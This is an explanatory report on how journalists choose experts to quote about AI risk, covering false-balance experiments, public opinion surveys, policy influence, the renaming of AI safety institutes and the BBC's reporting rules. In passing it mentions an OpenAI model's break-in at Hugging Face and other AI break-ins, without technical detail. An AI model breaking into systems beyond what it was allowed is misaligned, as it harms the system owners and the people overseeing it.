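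A fourth possibility is that two comments that cancel out still weaken the effect of the count. Koehler considers this less likely, because two typical reviews that didn't conflict didn't weaken it in the same way. But people who read the typical reviews didn't differ significantly from people who read the opposed ones either, so it seems early to rule this out.

If the result carries over to AI, quoting experts on both sides would mislead readers most about claims that experts have nearly settled, such as whether the lattice attack breaks current standards. It would mislead them little about extinction, where experts are divided. But Koehler tested only unnamed films and economic questions that few people feel strongly about, and he doesn't know whether unfamiliar science would make readers more sensitive to conflict or more willing to defer to the majority.

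### Why a statement of consensus can still help

Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments in which participants read claims by climate contrarians, either alone or beside a climate scientist's view. In both cases the contrarian claims lowered participants' estimates of how much experts agree, "regardless of the expertise of the contrarian source".

That phrase suggests that reporters can't count on readers to disregard a speaker who lacks the relevant knowledge, and that replacing an unqualified contrarian with a qualified one would achieve less than critics of epistemic trespassing might hope. Printing any contrarian lowered perceived agreement, although the size of the drop may have varied with the source.

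Some participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement, which described the view most experts hold. Their estimates of expert agreement didn't fall, and in some cases rose, despite the contrarian arguments they had just read. "If you can remind people about the consensus view, they take that up," Rapp said in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*.

Koehler's participants also knew where most experts stood, but the comments still affected them. The two results are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. Suppose (with invented figures) that people first think 80% of climate scientists agree. Reading a contrarian lowers their estimate to 70%, and reading a statement of the consensus then raises it to 88%. People who read only the statement say 94%. Imundo and Rapp would report that the statement worked, because 88 is above both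 70 and 80, while Koehler would compare 88 with 94 and report that the contrarian still distorted people's view.

The form of the statement probably matters too. Koehler cites research in which a vague remark, such as calling a speaker "one of the few who disagrees", didn't fully undo the effect of false balance. In another study he cites, a numerical statement about vaccines protected readers' own beliefs better when it appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists who held the majority view.

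### From what experts think to what readers think and do

The best-known experiments on readers' own beliefs concern vaccines and autism. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One gave claims for and against a link, one only claims for it, one only claims against it, and one was about something else. Readers of the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided.

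Their companion experiment, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), gave similar articles to 320 undergraduates and also asked whether they would have their future children vaccinated. Those who read the two-sided article were less inclined to do so. When Schmid and two colleagues planned a later study of false balance, they took an effect size of d = 0.34 from this earlier research, similar to Koehler's smaller effects.

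Dixon and Clarke's statistical analysis suggests that the two-sided article reduced readers' certainty by making them think experts were divided. That is plausible, but the researchers randomised which article people read, not their beliefs about experts, so some readers may have first found the case for a link persuasive and then assumed that experts had doubts too.

Other experiments gave less clear results. Koehler describes a 2004 experiment in which mentioning studies with opposite findings changed how certain the science seemed, but adding comments from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect. In a 2012 experiment, conflicting articles made one scientific question seem more uncertain and another seem less uncertain.

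Changing what people think experts believe is also much easier than changing what they believe themselves. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) measured both in 10,527 people. Telling participants how many climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change substantially corrected their estimates of that agreement (d = 0.47). It had much smaller effects on their own beliefs about climate change (d = 0.06 to 0.10) and their worry about it (d = 0.05), and no direct effect on their support for public action. At a d of 0.10, the average person who read the message scored higher on belief than about 54% of those who didn't.

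Perceived consensus may change personal belief more easily on some subjects and in some places than in others. Earlier American experiments found that similar climate messages did increase support for public action. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015) tested 206 American adults and found the effect its title describes.

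If readers judged a claim by the number of experts on each side, a story with five experts against one should mislead them less than a story with three against three. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this in three experiments with 887 people, nearly all German university students. Participants watched a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease, with either three supporters and three opponents of the vaccine or five supporters and one opponent.

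The debate made students less willing to be vaccinated, and the number of guests on each side made no detectable difference, even though at least 80% of students correctly recalled how many supporters took part. In the first two experiments, only one guest from each side spoke. In the third, every guest spoke, but Schmid and colleagues divided the same arguments among them, so five supporters made no more arguments than three.

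The content of the debate mattered more. Students' attitudes to the vaccine worsened less when a supporter answered the opponent's claims, and this effect accounted for 6% to 12% of the remaining variation. Warning students beforehand about false balance also helped, but it accounted for only about 2% to 4% of the variation, and in the third experiment it had no significant effect on general attitudes.

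None of these experiments measured what people went on to do. Participants answered questions about future children or an invented disease, and people often fail to act on what they tell a researcher. MMR vaccination did fall after 1998, but the fall can't be attributed to two-sided reporting in particular.

### Who speaks about AI, and what they say

No published experiment seems to have given readers the same warning about AI and varied only the field of the expert who gave it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) came closest in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, dividing 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, two read that AI's own electricity use could rival that of whole countries, and the last read nothing. For each message, one version credited scientists and the other a news article.

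Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The favourable message raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from scientists and by 20.7 when it came from the news. The unfavourable message lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from scientists and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The two messages therefore left people about 50 points apart, while changing the source moved them by about two points at most. The source affected only one of the study's many outcomes, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI in it.

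Opinions about policy moved less than beliefs did, much as they had for climate change. The unfavourable message raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points on the same scale. It also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although the text was only about energy. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which reading about one danger from AI didn't make people complacent about others.

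Brodeur and colleagues changed only a few words to vary the source. A news article about energy research also reports what scientists found, so readers may not have seen much difference between a newspaper and a scientist. They might see a bigger difference between a Nobel laureate and a company spokesman. Each group had about 430 people, and a comparison of two groups that size will often miss a difference smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

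Still, a bigger contrast, between human and AI authors, produced much the same result. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 people read an argument for one of four policies. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. Readers who thought an AI had written the argument found it no less persuasive than the others did. Audiences may therefore not discount a computer scientist's views on unemployment either.

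Weaker evidence suggests that famous names can sway at least some people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of American conservatives and liberals who turned a dial to show their reactions to messages about AI risk. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

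An event may be more persuasive than a prediction, whoever makes the prediction. But Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. The second script also left out an argument that AI makes people stupid, and included a new one that AI is dehumanising and an acknowledgement that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes might have made it more persuasive. The test also can't show how the groups would have reacted if a professor, rather than three company heads, had given the July warning.

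In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the paper argues for campaigning on everyday harms.

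This method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last because the others are stronger, even if it would worry people who read it alone, as the extinction headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The test also compared subjects, not speakers. It is good evidence that a reporter who interviews a labour economist will hold more people's attention than one who interviews someone about extinction, but it did not measure which of the two interviewees readers would believe on the same subject.

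A single evening event about extinction risk from AI can change people's minds considerably. At the Harvard event in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk if AI development continues unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

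The event had no comparison group, and some of its self-selected audience may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. But the pattern fits the idea that experts have the most influence on people who have heard few other experts, and most newspaper readers have probably heard few experts on AI.

### Which risks people tell apart, and whom they trust

People seem to have a few particular fears about AI and a general unease about the other risks. Travis M. asked people about 16 concerns in *What's scaring people about AI?* Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried them most, and most of the others drew similar levels of concern. A reader who feels only a general unease about loss of control and biased software, for example, is unlikely to notice that a reporter has asked the wrong kind of specialist about one of them.

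Many Americans are ready to believe that advanced AI is dangerous. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the issue, half of respondents thought it very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. The phrase "without proper safeguards" probably raised that figure, since few people would expect good results from any powerful technology without safeguards.

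Trippenbach and colleagues report a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. If readers applied that distrust to what they read, heavy use of company sources would mislead them less than critics fear. But readers can do this only if they notice where the speaker works, which the label "AI expert" doesn't show.

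Americans also see AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which surveyed a panel between 2023 and 2025. This is mainly because they believe AI science is causing unintended consequences. That belief is a doubt about the scientists' prudence, and someone can think a scientist reckless but still trust what the scientist says about how a system works. The doubt might even make a warning from someone who builds AI more convincing, because the warning would sound like a confession.

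The survey treated "AI scientists" as a single group. A person who distrusts them might be thinking of an engineer at OpenAI, a professor who audits hiring software or a safety researcher who wants the engineer's work stopped. Without separate figures for each kind of expert, reporters can't know whether naming a speaker's field would raise or lower readers' trust.

Support for regulating AI may also depend less on people's attitudes to the companies than on how dangerous they think AI is. In the seven-country survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, while trust in technology firms was not significantly related to support. These are correlations, so people who favour regulation for other reasons may be more willing to call AI risky.

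### The experiment that would settle the point

Research has lacked a test that separates the effect of the author from the effect of the text. Field's survey of AI researchers couldn't separate them because its reading passages differed in both author and content.

A better experiment would vary how a short news story describes the expert and keep every other word the same. The table lists the features worth varying.

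| Feature | Versions | What the comparison would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field | Machine learning, AI safety, cybersecurity, AI ethics | Whether readers believe some fields more than others |
| Label | "AI expert" or the exact field | Whether a vague title hides something readers would use |
| Employer | AI company, university, campaign group | Whether readers discount people with a stake in the answer |
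| Claim | A break-in by an AI model, or the chance of extinction | Whether readers trust an expert more on the expert's own subject |
| Other voices | None, or an expert who disagrees | Whether any of these effects survives a reply |

The fourth row matters most for the complaint about borrowed authority. If readers believed a machine learning researcher about a break-in as readily as they believed a security specialist, even when the story gave the expert's exact field, they would be treating AI as one subject. If they believed the security specialist more, an accurate label would let them partly correct for borrowed authority themselves.

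Researchers could avoid deceiving anyone by finding real experts in each field who were willing to put their names to the same sentences. They should use several stories and several experts from each field, or a result might reflect one person's reputation. Afterwards they would ask participants what they thought most experts believed and what they believed themselves. To measure behaviour, they could give participants a small payment to keep or donate to a group working on the risk in the story.

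The sample would have to be large. If describing the expert differently changed beliefs by 0.1 standard deviations, about the largest effect of the 27-country climate message, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect whether the effect was 0.1 larger for one claim than for another, they would need about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or some 12,500 altogether. This is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 for their experiments. It would cost less if each person read several stories.

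Changing only the expert's job title while keeping the words the same leaves out much of what happens when a reporter chooses an expert. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher would rarely give the same answer, so choosing a speaker usually means choosing a message. The experiments by Brodeur and colleagues and by Schmid and colleagues suggest that the message has a much larger effect than the speaker. A second part of the study should therefore put one question, such as what the break-ins by AI models mean, to several people in each field and print their answers in their own words. If those answers changed readers' beliefs in different directions while a change of job title did nothing, the choice of expert would matter a great deal, but only because of what each expert said.

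## Whether the choice of expert changes what governments do

Critics of how reporters choose experts worry about officials as well as ordinary readers. If a minister learns about AI mainly from stories that quote company heads and people who fear extinction, they argue, the minister will pay for research on extinction and ask the companies what the law should be. The argument has four steps:

1. Reporters choose some kinds of expert over others.
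2. Those experts' concerns determine what the coverage presents as the problem.
3. Officials come to see the problem the same way.
4. Governments spend money and pass laws to match.

Shapiro's model assumes that readers support policies to match what they believe, so it can't serve as evidence that governments follow the news.

### How much evidence each step has

Reporters' choice of speakers is the best-documented step, because people from companies were the largest group of speakers, or tied for the largest, in every count of AI coverage. It is harder to show that the speakers determine what a story treats as the problem, since reporters also pick speakers to suit the story.

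Most of the evidence that officials take their view of a problem from the news concerns subjects other than AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reviews some of it. In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that the news media strongly influenced which issues people thought about, but had less influence on what people thought about them. This is a problem for the critics, whose argument depends on coverage changing how officials define AI risk, not just how often they think about it. A later Swedish study found that people came to see issues as more important when the traditional media covered them more.

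Whether the media, politicians or the public lead the debate seems to vary by country. In Britain the national media tend to lead it, although politicians influence them in turn. American legislators tend to respond to the public. In Sweden in the 1980s and 1990s, the closest of these examples to AI, voters took their opinions on computers and robots from the political parties.

Nobody seems to have measured whether officials who work on AI adopt the definitions of the problem they see in the news, so the claim that they do is an inference. It is also an inference that those definitions then affect budgets and laws. Officials presumably spend money on what they think the problem is, but no study seems to have traced a particular AI budget or statute back to news coverage.

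The closest evidence on this question comes from research on parliaments. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared debates in the United States, the European Union, Singapore and Switzerland. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. News coverage rose at the same time, so legislators may have been following the news, or legislators and reporters may both have been reacting to ChatGPT.

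According to *When Politicians Talk AI*, the legislatures also had different priorities. The Americans emphasised defence, Singapore emphasised innovation and the workforce, and the EU emphasised ethical governance. The Swiss said little about AI and mostly discussed regulation. Reports about the same few companies reached all four places, which suggests that domestic politics mattered more than the news. But news coverage also differed by country. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a study in which American articles on generative AI focused more on business, and British and Australian articles more on regulation and security. A country's politics could have shaped both its debates and its news coverage.

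### Who wrote about AI in Swedish newspapers

Bruinsma and colleagues also studied who was leading the argument about AI in Sweden. They searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 out of 318 that were really about it. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided these among themselves and recorded which kind of risk, if any, was central to each argument. Short-term risks were concrete problems here and now, while long-term risks were hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

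Academics wrote 31 of the 74 opinion pieces on AI, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and people from companies co-wrote the other four. Such pieces became much more common after ChatGPT's release, and those about short-term risks increased the most. Only 11 pieces in the whole period were about long-term risks, and politicians wrote none of them. The researchers concluded that an academic elite, rather than a political one, was steering the debate.

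That conclusion covers only opinion pages. The sample contains no news reports or parliamentary debates, so it can't show whether the media or politicians took up AI first. Politicians also have less need to write opinion articles, since a minister who wants a law on AI can propose one. Some of the articles reacted to policy. Ten were about regulation, including criticism of the EU's AI law, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared.

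The sample is small, and only one person seems to have coded each article. The published figures also contain an error, since the total for politicians is 14 articles but the entries for each kind of risk add up to 12.

The breakdown by academic discipline is more useful for judging whether the choice of speaker determines which risks readers hear about. Computer science was the most common discipline, with 15 entries. Thirteen concerned short-term risks and none concerned long-term ones. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of the pieces on long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote all four of the mathematics pieces on it. If editors had turned that person down, Swedish opinion pages would have carried noticeably fewer warnings about long-term risk. The pattern may not hold elsewhere, because Bruinsma and colleagues think computer scientists and AI developers in the United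 States talk about long-term risk more.

### Two institutes that dropped "safety" from their names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the November 2023 summit and renamed them in 2025. These changes are a good place to look for any influence of coverage on policy, because each government had to say which risks it cared about.

The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The technology department said the institute would concentrate on security risks, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would have a new team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the change as a way to protect citizens and help the economy grow.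 He also said that the institute's work wouldn't change, which is hard to reconcile with excluding some subjects from its focus. But the institute did keep testing the most capable models and studying how people might lose control of them. In July it launched an international fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. It stayed within NIST and continued to test models under voluntary agreements with companies. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity and biosecurity risks. The department also gave it the new jobs of assessing foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and resisting foreign regulation that might burden American companies. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained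 that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". In March, *Wired* had reported that NIST removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the institute's research partners and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

Neither government cited news coverage as a reason in its announcement, and politics is a simpler explanation. President Trump took office in January 2025, and on 11 February his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its institute three days later. The British government may have wanted to please Washington, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

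If the British government had simply followed the news, it would probably have made different changes. Allaham and colleagues counted more coverage of bias than of extinction and loss of control, yet Britain told its institute not to focus on bias and let it keep studying loss of control. The American changes fit the news better, because right-leaning outlets had published many stories about chatbots that favoured the left. But Republican officials and right-leaning editors may have shared that grievance without getting it from each other.

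Coverage is more likely to have influenced the founding of the British institute. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* that called for slowing the race to build "God-like AI". Two months later the government appointed him to chair the taskforce that became the institute. Officials may have noticed Hogarth because of his essay, or may already have known him through his work.

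### Who got to answer Dario Amodei

A dispute in late 2026 helps show how the choice of sources defines a policy question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, the head of Anthropic proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier models, the most capable ones.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), in *Newsweek*, gives the fullest news account of the principles. Under them, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself without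 human involvement. The law would also moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

Amodei wrote that the tests should cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. AI safety researchers and security specialists could judge most of that list, with help from biologists. Ethics researchers would mainly notice what the list leaves out. None of the five principles deals directly with lost jobs, discrimination or surveillance, although Amodei had named "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

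Any story about Amodei's proposals had to include him, so reporters' choice of experts shows mainly in whom they picked to answer him. The first report from the news site Axios, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), quoted nobody else. Two days later Axios published a column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), which gave the views of five company leaders: Amodei, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. The column quoted David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, under the heading "The other side". It also cited "AI safety advocates" without naming any.

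*Newsweek* consulted two professors of public policy, Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan and Steven Cohen of Columbia University. The left-wing site Common Dreams chose people who wanted much stricter rules. Its *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported AI safety experts' warnings that the CEO's plan would still allow dangerous progress. It also covered a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, and to pause advanced AI until federal safeguards were in place.

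| Story | Who answered Amodei | What the dispute seemed to be about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VandeHei and Allen (Axios) | A presidential adviser and unnamed safety advocates | Whether the rules would protect the public or the largest companies |
| Stanton (*Newsweek*) | Two professors of public policy | Whether Congress could pass such a law |
| Common Dreams | AI safety experts and two members of Congress | Whether the plan was too weak |

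A reader's idea of the question before Congress would have depended on which one of these stories they read, but all three disputes concern how strictly the government should control very capable AI. Someone who studies biased hiring software might have objected that Congress should start with a different problem. Neither Axios piece quoted an ethics researcher, or a named researcher in safety or security. An editor could fairly reply that a story about one bill needn't cover every harm the bill leaves out, but that defence is weaker if nearly all coverage of AI law starts from a company's proposals.

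The choice of people also affected how much support Amodei seemed to have. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the most powerful AI companies were "begging to be slowed down or stopped". The conservative *National Review*, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The other company heads had called for limits, but not necessarily the ones Amodei wanted. Altman and Brockman wanted a shared limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and Hassabis endorsed a call from Britain's prime minister for a global pact on human control.

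Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford and small ones can't, and said it wouldn't work for the many small models that businesses customise. VandeHei and Allen answered that small models can be dangerous too. But Amodei's principles were for frontier models, so the first question was whether a law based on them would apply to small models at all. Someone who drafts technology law could have explained to readers how that depends on the definition of "frontier".

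The other question was whether the speed limit would slow AI development. Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic itself had adopted a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested both policies using a forecasting group's model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were no longer than this because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If delay grew in proportion to the 60-day result, gaining one year would take a wait of about 174 days. It would probably take longer, since the 14-day wait produced more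 delay per day of waiting than the 60-day wait did. These results depend on the assumptions of one forecasting model, but they address the proposal more directly than anything Sacks or the company heads said.

Reporters can also test a proposal without quoting another person. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) mentioned that a day earlier Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. Readers learned from this that companies were already using AI to improve AI.

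The communication scholar Dave Karpf had objected in September to letting a company head define the problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In November, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. That answers part of Karpf's question, although Amodei was still the one proposing the rules.

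### Heavy coverage and no new law

Coverage of Amodei's first essay did not quickly change the law. Three days after he published it, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described urgent warnings from the industry and inaction in Washington. In early December, VandeHei and Allen wrote that there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement". Prominent coverage was not enough to move Congress in the autumn of 2026, which should have been an easy case.

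On 29 September, 17 days after the first essay, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Amodei, it recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had asked for. Officials may have been responding to the headlines, but the companies were also dealing with the White House directly, so the accord is weak evidence that news coverage influenced the government.

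Eleven weeks is very little time for Congress to act, and coverage might influence policy more slowly, through elections. Parthasarathy told Stanton that voters had used the November midterms to say they were "unhappy about AI", and that Democrats seemed to be taking this seriously. The Democrats don't take control of Congress until January 2027, and Cohen expected President Trump to veto whatever they passed. Voters could also have become unhappy for reasons that had little to do with the experts they read, such as a lost job or a higher electricity bill.

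### Experts who reach officials without the press

Governments also hear from experts directly. In May 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and in July Amodei gave written testimony to a Senate committee. In October *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding a fellowship that placed specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. If these people shaped what officials see as the problem, reporters may have quoted them because they were already influential, in which case the coverage would match the policy without having caused it.

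Coverage can also follow a government's priorities. Bruinsma and colleagues describe a Canadian study arguing that established media avoided controversies about AI while the country was promoting its AI industry as a national imperative. The study also found that journalists were in a weaker position than technology experts. In that account, the national effort to promote AI influenced which experts and criticisms the media covered.

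Direct access doesn't guarantee influence either. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei recalled that most policymakers had been hard to convince that AI needed more than a hands-off approach, because at the time it looked like an ordinary consumer technology. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, settled for smaller requests such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports. On his account, what AI could visibly do mattered more to officials than who warned them. That would also help explain why debate surged in so many parliaments after ChatGPT's release.

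The clearest documented example of direct influence is a draft bill that Anthropic wrote. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said policymakers had wanted to see what the company's ideas would look like as legislation, so it had shared the text with "a small number of congressional offices". Congressional staff therefore had the company's definition of the problem, in legal language, before the public knew the draft existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduced Cimino's statement and criticised both the bill and the decision to circulate it.

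After someone leaked the draft in October, AI safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The press still affected the proposed law, because publication let outside experts read it, whichever of them reporters chose to quote.

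## Which rules for choosing experts might work

Several critics of how reporters choose experts have proposed rules for choosing better. Hardly anyone has tested these rules on AI coverage, so most of the evidence comes from science reporting, where the BBC has been revising its own rules since 2011.

### What the BBC changed

The BBC's first reforms followed the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011). The geneticist Steve Jones assessed the coverage for the review, and researchers at Imperial College London analysed a sample of it. Jones thought the coverage was good overall, but he said the BBC had applied its impartiality rules in an "over-rigid" way and given too much attention to marginal opinions on subjects such as the MMR vaccine and climate change. He also thought BBC News drew on too few sources. Managers agreed to appoint a science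 editor, whose duties would include improving the newsroom's database of interviewees. They also promised online training on impartiality and seminars with scientists.

David Jordan, the BBC's director of editorial policy, told a committee of MPs that Jones wanted dissenting voices on climate science kept off the air, and that the BBC disagreed. In the committee's 2014 report, *Communicating climate science*, Jones called this a strong misrepresentation. He cited the radio programme *Today*, whose producers had reportedly tried more than a dozen qualified climate scientists to find someone to oppose a new IPCC report. They found nobody, so they gave a retired geologist with no background in the field as much airtime as a well-known expert.

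Listeners would have learned more from hearing about the failed search than from the geologist. Reporters who cover AI could make it a rule to disclose such searches, with almost no extra work. If six cryptographers decline to dispute a finding because they think it is right, rather than because they are busy, the reporter should say so in the story.

The MPs were also surprised that the BBC's new science training involved no direct contact with scientists. Ponsford (2014), in *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management*, reported that Jones accused BBC News of "sticking two fingers up" at its own management. A BBC spokesman replied in Press Gazette that most of its interviews on the subject were with climate scientists, but impartiality required it to air dissenting voices too.

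The BBC issued firmer guidance only after a regulator intervened. In August 2017 Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group, made false claims about the climate in an interview on *Today*. Ofcom, which regulates British broadcasting, ruled that the programme hadn't challenged him enough. In September 2018 the BBC sent its journalists a four-page note on reporting climate change and offered them an hour's training (Hickman, 2018, *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*).

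In the BBC's note, *Climate change*, managers told staff they didn't need a "denier" for balance, any more than they needed someone to deny last Saturday's football score. Sceptics could still debate how fast the climate would change or what governments should do, as long as the audience learned who they represented and whether they spoke with scientific authority. Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist who reviewed the note for Hickman, welcomed it but wanted a clearer account of what counts as false balance.

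Denial of climate science did become rarer on television. *Climate delay discourses present in global mainstream television coverage*, by Painter, Ettinger and colleagues, examined how 30 news programmes in five countries covered an IPCC report in 2021. Mainstream channels, including the BBC, carried much less denial than they had during the previous round of reports in 2013 and 2014, according to The Conversation. But the study covered channels in several countries, and newspapers, to which the BBC's guidance didn't apply, had also changed. The guidance may have helped, but this evidence can't show how much.

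The BBC's *Impartiality*, part of the guidelines that took effect in September 2025, requires staff to report where a consensus lies and give it due weight, without describing it as self-evident fact. This rule suits AI, where opinion may change with each new model. It is harder to reconcile with the 2018 note, in which the BBC accepted man-made climate change as established. A writer in Documentary objected that the 2025 guidelines rank impartiality above accuracy. A producer who took that ranking literally might look for another geologist to dispute climate change, although the same guidelines say that minority views needn't get similar prominence.

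### A sentence about where experts stand

A weight-of-evidence statement is the most direct answer to the complaint about false balance. The reporter gives the claim, the group of experts, the share who accept it and the date. For example, a reporter could write, "In a survey of 475 AI researchers, taken before the current models appeared, 76% thought that scaling up present methods was unlikely to produce AGI." Experiments on other topics suggest that such statements give readers a more accurate idea of what experts think, but change readers' own beliefs much less.

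The MPs suggested borrowing a rule from election coverage, under which a party's past or likely success determines how much airtime it gets. A reporter could apply the rule to AI risk by using surveys of experts to divide up space, but this would work only if the surveys had asked the right experts. Elections have an agreed list of voters, but there is no agreed list of experts on AI risk, so the surveys' organisers would be deciding whose opinion counts.

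*The problem of false balance when reporting on science* (Ellerton, 2014) recommends that reporters first determine exactly which field a question belongs to, then ask people who work and publish in that field. This rule would have kept the geologist off *Today*. Applied strictly, though, it would also exclude many good security specialists, who break into networks for a living and never publish a paper. Similarly, the MPs wanted non-scientists to stay in the debate because scientists haven't uncovered every fraud and mistake in science themselves.

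Reporters can draw on standing panels and international assessments, which can gather expert views in advance. The BBC could be firm about climate change in 2018 because it adopted the IPCC's position. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose contributors disagree about how severe the risks may become. A reporter can cite it as evidence of that disagreement rather than for a shared position. On a narrow technical claim, the responsible body can sometimes give a direct answer quickly. NIST stated its view of the lattice results three days after Anthropic published them.

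A yearly assessment is too infrequent to cover breaking news, and whoever appoints the panel decides which fields it draws on. Reporters can also misread a good assessment. Hawkins disputed the BBC note's suggestion that most climate scientists thought warming could become irreversible at 2°C. If he was right, the note overstated the scientific consensus, even though it was meant to prevent false balance.

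### Replacing "AI expert" with a description

Describing a speaker's field, employer and funding answers the complaints that people from companies pass for neutral experts and that reporters treat expertise in one field as authority in another. The BBC's test for what to include is whether the audience would be misled without it. The test applies to charities, think tanks and university scientists as well as companies.

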